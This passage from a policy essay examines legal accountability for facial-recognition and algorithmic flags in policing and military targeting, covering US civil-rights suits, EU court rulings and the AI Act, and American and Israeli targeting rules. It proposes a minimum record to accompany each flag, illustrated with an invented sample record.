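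Lawyers have therefore concentrated on what officers left out of warrant applications. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, alleges that an officer named O'Connell sought a warrant for him over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The suspect was supposedly a regular there, though Dillon lived in another part of the state. The application allegedly omitted the poor quality of the picture and a licence-plate search that had not found Dillon's vehicles in the county around that time. If he can prove this, the match itself will matter less than the officer's failure to disclose evidence against it. Meredith similarly wrote of Osorio's case that there was "good reason" to doubt that a judge who knew all the facts would have issued the warrant.

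A plaintiff can also sue the city. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) it is liable only for its own policies and customs, not for every wrong its officers commit. A plaintiff can also argue that the city failed to train its officers, if the failure amounts to deliberate indifference. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) suggests that this argument may decide a case in Nevada.

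In Osorio's case, the department's policy treated face matches only as leads. Such a rule protects innocent people if officers follow it. A detective who breaks it looks worse, and the city can more easily blame him. To hold the city liable, a plaintiff would have to show that the detective's superiors knew officers ignored the rule and let them continue.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that she spent six months in jail after software linked her to a series of bank frauds. She wants $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Williams received $300,000 from Detroit, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial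 recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, so even generous settlements would cost little compared with police budgets.

Police officers almost never pay damages themselves. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against the police. Having to pay compensation might therefore persuade a city to change its rules, as Detroit did, but it is unlikely to make an individual reviewer more careful.

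Section 1983 does not normally cover federal agents, such as the immigration officers who use Mobile Fortify. The Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue them personally for violating the Constitution. Someone they wrongly arrest can claim compensation from the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but without a jury or punitive damages.

The software cannot be held legally responsible. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, stresses that AI systems have no agency and treats police reliance on them partly as a problem of how ignorance arises. A detective who never asks how his software works may benefit from that ignorance in court, because he can say he honestly believed the match. Rulings like Meredith's reduce that benefit by making the belief insufficient without corroboration.

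### What European courts require

European judges have paid more attention to the system that produces the flag. The most important case for policing is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which a Belgian human rights group challenged the screening of air passengers. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking records to a police unit, which looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals by comparing the records with databases and with criteria that officials set in advance.

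The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the screening to continue within limits, but barred self-learning AI that could change the criteria or their weights without human review, because the directive requires the criteria to be set in advance. The court added that the opacity of these systems might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched a passenger, which would deprive that passenger of an effective remedy in court. It also required a human to review each match individually. This was necessary because, by the court's account, at least five in six of the people matched in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false positives.

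The judgment binds police who screen passengers, but it interprets only that directive. A police force could argue that its own model was trained once, on old data, and no longer changes. That would answer the objection about changing criteria but not the one about understanding why the model produced a match, since a fixed model can be just as opaque. The right to an effective remedy applies throughout EU law, so a court could use the same reasoning against other flags given without reasons.

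In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, neither company would have been properly answerable, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not have known how the score was produced.

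This reasoning fits reviewers who approve almost everything. If a police officer draws strongly on a flag, his signature would not make the decision a human one. However, *SCHUFA* is a ruling on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not cover the police when they investigate or prevent crime. That work comes under the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 of the directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a court might well read it the same way. But it lets national law authorise such decisions with safeguards that include at least the right to human intervention.

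*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what an affected person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not suffice. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

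After this judgment, a person refused a phone contract can demand a better explanation than a person arrested by the police can. The court interpreted the GDPR's right of access, which expressly includes information about the logic of an automated decision. The equivalent right in the Law Enforcement Directive does not mention logic, and states may restrict it to protect an investigation.

Europeans can also claim compensation. The Law Enforcement Directive requires states to provide compensation for damage caused by unlawful data processing, and the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone unlawfully detained an enforceable right to it. Plaintiffs must show that the processing or detention was unlawful, but they do not face an American-style immunity.

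### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, regulates systems before anyone comes to harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's duties. As of December 2026, police forces must therefore observe the Act's bans but not yet most of its oversight rules.

| Provision | Effect on flags | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
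| Article 5(1)(d) | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(h) and 5(3) | Restricts live face recognition by police in public places, and forbids harmful legal decisions based solely on its output | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14 | Requires designs that let reviewers understand the system's limits, resist automation bias and reject its output | 2 December 2027 |
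| Article 26(10) | Forbids police to take harmful legal decisions based solely on a face search of recorded images | 2 December 2027 |

The ban on prediction does not apply to software that supports a human assessment "based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The word "solely" will also lead to disputes, since a police force could add a few facts about past offences to a profile and claim to be outside the ban. Chicago's model did not distinguish between the risk of shooting someone and the risk of being shot, but the Act treats them differently. A similar score, built from the deaths of a man's associates, would probably be unlawful if police used it to predict that he would shoot someone. The ban would not apply if they used it to predict that he would be shot, because the Act classes assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim as high-risk but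 permitted.

The duties that deal most directly with the reviewer have been postponed. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, though the law may exempt police and border agencies from this requirement as disproportionate. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the December 2027 date covers law enforcement, border management and biometrics. EU negotiators delayed these duties partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley.

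Some police systems may have even longer to comply. Cooley lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The original Act applied that date to systems already on the market, and this still seems the better reading, because otherwise the 2027 date for law enforcement would have very little effect.

It is less clear when people gain the right to an explanation. Article 86 entitles someone seriously affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in it, subject to exceptions in other laws. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and its original starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed, so a suspect could argue that he already has this right. But the rules defining which systems are high-risk appear to be among those postponed. Until they apply, a police force can answer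 that it has no high-risk systems to explain.

None of this protects a person whom an army flags as a target, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act would not regulate an army's use of such a system to choose whom to kill, even if the system gave no reasons for its flags. If a police force borrowed the same system to find suspects, the Act would cover that use, and its ban on predicting crime from profiling alone would apply.

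## What should accompany a flag before anyone acts on it?

The EU's AI Act exempts armies, but some armies already require their staff to write down a case for each target. Most of these requirements are older than systems like Lavender, and they are a fair guide to what a reviewer should have in front of her.

### The American target folder

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), since replaced by a later version, sets out how American staff should prepare a target. It lists five kinds of target: people, facilities, equipment, organisations and "virtual" targets such as websites. Staff build an electronic folder for each target. A person's folder starts with his name and aliases, a unique identifier, his last known location (which can be as vague as a country), and his function and importance to the enemy.

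Staff must add more information about the target before other agencies can review him. They describe him physically, or record enough about his habits, phones and accounts to tell him apart from other people. A photograph is "highly desired, but not required". They also explain what he does for the enemy, predict what would change if he stopped, list their sources and note any civilians near him. Each statement has a date, and the analyst has to choose a level of confidence in it. If she doesn't, the database enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

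The manual includes a sample folder for John Doe, the leader of a terrorist group called BadPeople, who has a scar on his lower right leg. According to the folder, losing him would damage the group's morale badly and for a long time, but would disrupt its attacks only lightly and briefly. An officer who read this might well ask whether killing him was worthwhile, but a score of 87 would give the officer no reason to ask. The folder also gives the serial number, originator and date of each intelligence report, so a reviewer can look it up.

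Nothing in the sample suggests that Doe might not be the leader. Staff can record what they don't know about a target in an optional field called "Intelligence Gaps".

### Vetting and validation

Once a folder is complete, intelligence agencies vet it by checking the intelligence behind it. The CIA and three other agencies normally take part. They look at nine elements, including the target's identity, location, function and sources, and each agency agrees, agrees with comments, disagrees with reasons, or abstains because it has no relevant expertise or intelligence. They usually get ten working days for a batch of about 20 targets. A command can ask for answers within 48 hours, but it must name the imminent operation or other urgent need that justifies the hurry rather than just citing "operational necessity".

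Validation comes next. A designated senior officer, advised by a lawyer, decides whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The database records who validated the target, when and in which meeting.

Commanders can adapt the validation process but can't omit it, because a candidate doesn't count as a target until an authorised officer has validated it. They can skip vetting, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against it. Military personnel and equipment whose function is plainly military don't need vetting. That exemption is sensible for a tank, but would be dangerous if staff took a flag as proof that a man was plainly a fighter. In a crisis, forces may also attack targets that have neither a full folder nor any vetting. But the Joint Chiefs' manual warns in bold type that careless target development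 can have "negative strategic repercussions", as Aftergood (2016) noted in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

Under the manual, each command also sets a limit on how old the intelligence supporting a target may be. A target whose intelligence is older than that comes off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. This rule could have caught the seven-year-old imagery at Minab, but only if the version of the manual in force in 2026 still included it and Central Command had set a short enough limit.

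American targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), says that the decision to authorise a strike that might harm civilians may not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process". This rule covers only estimates of harm to bystanders, but it would be strange not to apply the same limit to identifying the target. The doctrine also says that the units planning a mission work better when they receive the reasoning behind their orders, though it offers no evidence for this.

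### Israel's 2006 ruling on targeted killings

Israeli law's own standard comes from a Supreme Court case, *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*, which considered whether the state broke the law by killing people who planned, launched or committed terrorist attacks. According to HaMoked (2006), an Israeli human rights organisation, the court rejected the petition but declined to call the policy as a whole lawful or unlawful, so whether a killing is lawful depends on the case.

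Aharon Barak, the court's retired president, set out what the army must do in each case. It needs well-founded, thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he has been doing. The army bears a heavy burden of proof, and if there is doubt, it must verify carefully before it attacks. It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, though Barak accepted that an arrest may be too dangerous for soldiers or bystanders. The expected harm to civilians must be proportionate. Afterwards, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and the circumstances of the attack, and the state may have to compensate an innocent victim.

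The ruling binds the Israeli state, but lawyers can dispute how far it governs a war like the one in Gaza. Barak treated militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Israeli government has since argued that it may attack members of an organised armed group for their membership alone. Even on that view, the army has to establish that the person it targets is a member. The IDF's written directives, as it describes them, would meet the demand for verification, but checking that the target had a man's voice plainly would not.

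Investigations of strikes have been slow. In July 2002, Israel dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza City to kill Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and also killed more than a dozen civilians. A special commission found in 2011 that failures in gathering and passing on intelligence had led to disproportionate harm, and it did not recommend criminal charges. After eight and a half years, investigators depend heavily on whatever people wrote down at the time.

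### Current rules and proposals

Most of the newer rules concern autonomous weapons or testing, and few would require anyone to show a reviewer the case against a particular person.

Since 2021, the Red Cross has urged governments to adopt a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any designed or used to attack people, and would restrict the rest. The recommendation has no legal force. The proposed ban would cover a weapon that selects and attacks a person by itself, but not software that recommends a person as a target to a reviewer.

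The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers advisory software. It is not legally binding, but the more than 50 governments that have endorsed it undertake to test military AI for clearly defined uses, train staff to resist automation bias, and keep documentation that the relevant defence personnel can audit. A government could do all of this and still give its reviewers flags with no supporting information, because an auditor can understand the system without knowing anything about the person it flagged.

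The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is binding within the American military. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't define what level is appropriate. A program that only recommends targets is generally not a weapon under the directive. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires it to tell Congress about a change within 30 days.

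Congress has discussed going further. In July 2026, Wilbanks and Chappell reported in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that senators were taking steps to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but that important gaps in civilian protection remained. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced a hearing on what military AI means for human rights. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed questions in *Questions for Congress* for members to ask defence officials about targeting and protections against civilian harm. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense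 Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, calls for robust safeguards in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. Hearings and recommendations are not legally binding, and a bill becomes binding only when it is enacted.

### A minimum record

No single rule requires everything a reviewer needs, but most of the parts already exist somewhere. One comes from police work in England and Wales, where a statutory code requires criminal investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect, and to keep anything they find that may be relevant. The American target folder has no equivalent requirement.

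The table lists the parts of a minimum record and the source of each. The parts marked as inferred follow from how these systems fail, and nobody named here has made them a rule.

| Part of the record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The claim about the person: what he does and for whom | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| The evidence, with a source and date for each item | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Facts that point the other way | The code for investigators in England and Wales; inferred for armies |
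| The measured error rate for people like this | Inferred. The Political Declaration asks for tests, but not for reviewers to see the results |
| Corroboration | The Detroit settlement, for arrests after a face match; inferred for other flags |
| A named reviewer with time to check and power to refuse | The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the name of whoever validates a target and suggest small batches; a right to refuse without penalty is inferred |
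| A log of the decision, including the threshold and any change to it | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, for decisions; inferred for thresholds |

Vetting provides some corroboration, because an agency with no intelligence or expertise of its own is supposed to abstain. But if two agencies both rely on the same intercepted call, their two votes are only one piece of evidence. The record should therefore show the original source of each item.

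The error rate is the hardest part to supply because a man belongs to many groups, and each may have a different rate. He might be grouped with people with scores in the eighties, men in their thirties or people with relatives abroad. A narrower group resembles him more closely but contains fewer past cases. If investigators confirmed 60 of 200 similar flags, or 30 per cent, the true precision probably lies between 24 and 37 per cent. If they confirmed three of ten, the percentage is the same, but the true precision could easily be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Reviewers should see the counts as well as the percentage, and if nobody has measured the rate, the record should include that fact.

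### Record 40-2291, completed

The invented record that showed only an identifier, a score and a threshold might look like this when filled in. The system looks for people who help smugglers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Identifier 40-2291 stands for a passport holder. An officer matched the passport to his phone contracts on 3 October 2026 |
| Claim | He helps a smuggling group move goods. Nobody claims that he is a member |
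| Proposed action | Stop his van at the border and search it |
| Score | 87 points, which is not a probability. The threshold is 80. The head of the unit lowered it from 90 on 28 September, to produce more flags |
| Evidence | Shares an address with a convicted smuggler, +40 (tenancy register, 4 March 2024). Changed phones three times, +30 (operators' records, January to August 2026). Frequent calls across the border, +17 (call records, June to September 2026) |
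| Facts that point the other way | The smuggler moved out two years before this man moved in (housing office, 12 October). Most of the calls are to his mother |
| Error rate | Investigators checked 200 earlier flags with scores of 80 to 89 and confirmed 60 |
| Corroboration | None |
| Reviewer | Name and rank. She had 40 minutes and no quota, and needs nobody's consent to refuse |
| Decision | Rejected on 12 October 2026. Without the address, the score is 47 |

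With this in front of her, the reviewer can reject the flag in a few minutes. A colleague may have spent an hour or two preparing it, mostly calling the housing office and finding out who the man was phoning. The software could have filled in the evidence, because it had used those facts to calculate the score.

The record would also help in a less obvious case. Suppose the two men really had lived together and the calls went to a known member of the group. The score of 87 would stand, but the reviewer would see that only three in ten such flags had proved correct and that nothing corroborated this one. She might approve a search of the van, but she would have poor grounds for an arrest.

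The log matters even though the police left this man alone. If reviewers kept rejecting flags because of old addresses, somebody could notice the pattern there and correct the data. An auditor could also see that the flag would not have reached a reviewer under the September threshold of 90.

### Objections to requiring a record

A full record takes time that soldiers may not have. At the manual's pace of 20 targets a session, vetting the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked would take 1,850 sessions. If each session took ten working days and the sessions ran one after another, vetting everyone would take more than 70 years.

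An army could run many sessions at once and let software assemble the evidence and dates, so the actual burden is much lower. But corroboration would still be slow, and an army that insisted on it would attack fewer people. That could do serious harm if some of those it leaves alone are fighters who go on to kill. The army could limit this harm by checking the most dangerous people first. For real emergencies, the manual's rule about expedited vetting is a good model. An officer who skips part of the record should have to write down what would happen during the delay, and complete the record afterwards. Without the second requirement, staff could treat every busy day as an emergency.

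Intelligence agencies won't put an informant's name in a file that hundreds of people can open. They don't need to, because the American folder identifies a report by its serial number, originator and date. A reviewer could also learn whether the informant had been right before without learning who he is. Sometimes an agency will refuse to disclose even this much, perhaps because only one person could have known the fact. The record should then state that the agency has withheld the basis, and a reviewer should not count the item as corroboration, even though this will occasionally protect a guilty person.

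A record that only the reviewer sees can't help anyone evade the system. The risk arises later, when a court or a family asks to see it. A judge could withhold details that would expose a method still in use, and release the claim, the error rate and the name of whoever approved the action. An agency can also publish the list of fields in the record, because knowing that reviewers check dates wouldn't help a smuggler.

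The most worrying objection is that staff can fill in a form without thinking. Repeated reviews of the Minab entry failed to correct it. In the sample folder for John Doe, the field for civilian harm reads "No collateral damage considerations submitted", which could mean that people looked and found none, or that nobody looked. A full record, like other explanations, could also persuade reviewers to accept wrong flags.

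Better form fields help a little, such as a required entry for when and where somebody last looked for contrary facts. Testing the reviewers would help more. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An agency could likewise plant flags for invented people among the real ones, each with a deliberate error such as an expired address. If reviewers approved 18 of 20 planted flags, their supervisors would know that the record had become a formality. The agency would need a reliable way to stop a planted flag before anyone acted on it.

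An army can require a minimum record with each flag and still use the software. This matters because unaided humans may do worse. An army that distrusts its software may fall back on rumour or a frightened soldier's guess, and the officer who preferred a statistical mechanism to a grieving soldier had a point. The record must also include a measured error rate, without which nobody can know that the software is better.

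A more precise objection is that reviewers with more information will also reject some correct flags. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 flags are correct, and that a full record leads reviewers to reject 60 of the 100 false positives but also 45 of the correct flags. They approve 895 people, of whom 855 are correctly flagged, so precision rises from 90 to about 95.5 per cent. This spares 60 innocent people from harm, but the agency misses 45 people it was right to look for. That is a very good trade if the flags lead to air strikes on sleeping families, but it may be a bad one if they lead to offers of help.

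### From social services to killing

Decision theory gives a rule for how sure someone should be before acting. If *H* is the harm of acting on a wrong flag and *G* is the good of acting on a correct one, then acting does more good than harm on average when the chance that the flag is correct exceeds *H* / (*G* + *H*). If a mistake does a quarter as much harm as a success does good, the chance must exceed 20 per cent; if it does nine times as much, the chance must exceed 90 per cent. A search based on record 40-2291, with its precision of 30 per cent, would do more good than harm on average only if a mistake did less than about 43 per cent as much harm as a success does good.

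The rule shows why one threshold can't suit every use, but it doesn't set the values of *H* and *G*, and people will disagree about them. It also doesn't account for the objections to blaming someone on statistics alone, so an arrest needs corroboration even when the score is an accurate probability.

Low precision is acceptable if a flag leads only to an offer of social services, and the record could then consist of the claim, the evidence with dates and the error rate. Chicago's warning visits went beyond such an offer. A person who turns down help should face no consequences, and officers on patrol should not see the flag.

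For an arrest, the record needs all seven parts. Detroit's requirement of independent evidence for face matches could also apply to other flags. The officer should also give the judge the record itself, including the facts that weigh against the arrest.

Killing someone requires more than the full record because, unlike detention, it can't be reversed when a mistake is discovered. Under the Israeli ruling, arrest must not be a reasonable alternative, and an independent investigation must follow the strike. The American manual adds a lawyer's advice before validation. What reportedly went wrong in Gaza suggests two more conditions. Somebody should confirm shortly before the strike that the man in the house is the man in the record, since phones change hands. A second person who didn't prepare the record should also approve it. The EU will require two people to confirm some biometric matches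 before anyone acts on them, and a lower standard for an air strike would be hard to defend.

These conditions suit planned attacks. Soldiers under fire don't need a record to identify the man shooting at them, and usually nobody has flagged him.

### Uses to bar outright

A rule with conditions is easier to relax than a flat prohibition. According to the Washington Post, the Israeli army relaxed its requirement for human sources when the war began, and nobody had to repeal a law first. A flat prohibition also makes it easier for a junior officer to refuse an order that plainly violates it.

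Killing someone on the basis of a flag alone, however high the score, is a good candidate for prohibition. So is killing someone because of a forecast of what he will do, with no evidence of what he has done or what role he holds. His death would prevent anyone from finding out whether the forecast was true.

These prohibitions would apply to the attack, not the software, so analysts could still use a flag to decide whom to investigate. An army might object that a ban would make it less precise, because it might shell a whole neighbourhood if it couldn't strike the people its software named. But shelling a neighbourhood without aiming at a military target is already illegal.

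Enforcement is a bigger problem. Outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer saw before a strike, and an army that broke the rule would hold nearly all the evidence. An inspector would need at least access to the logs and a guarantee that nobody could alter them afterwards.
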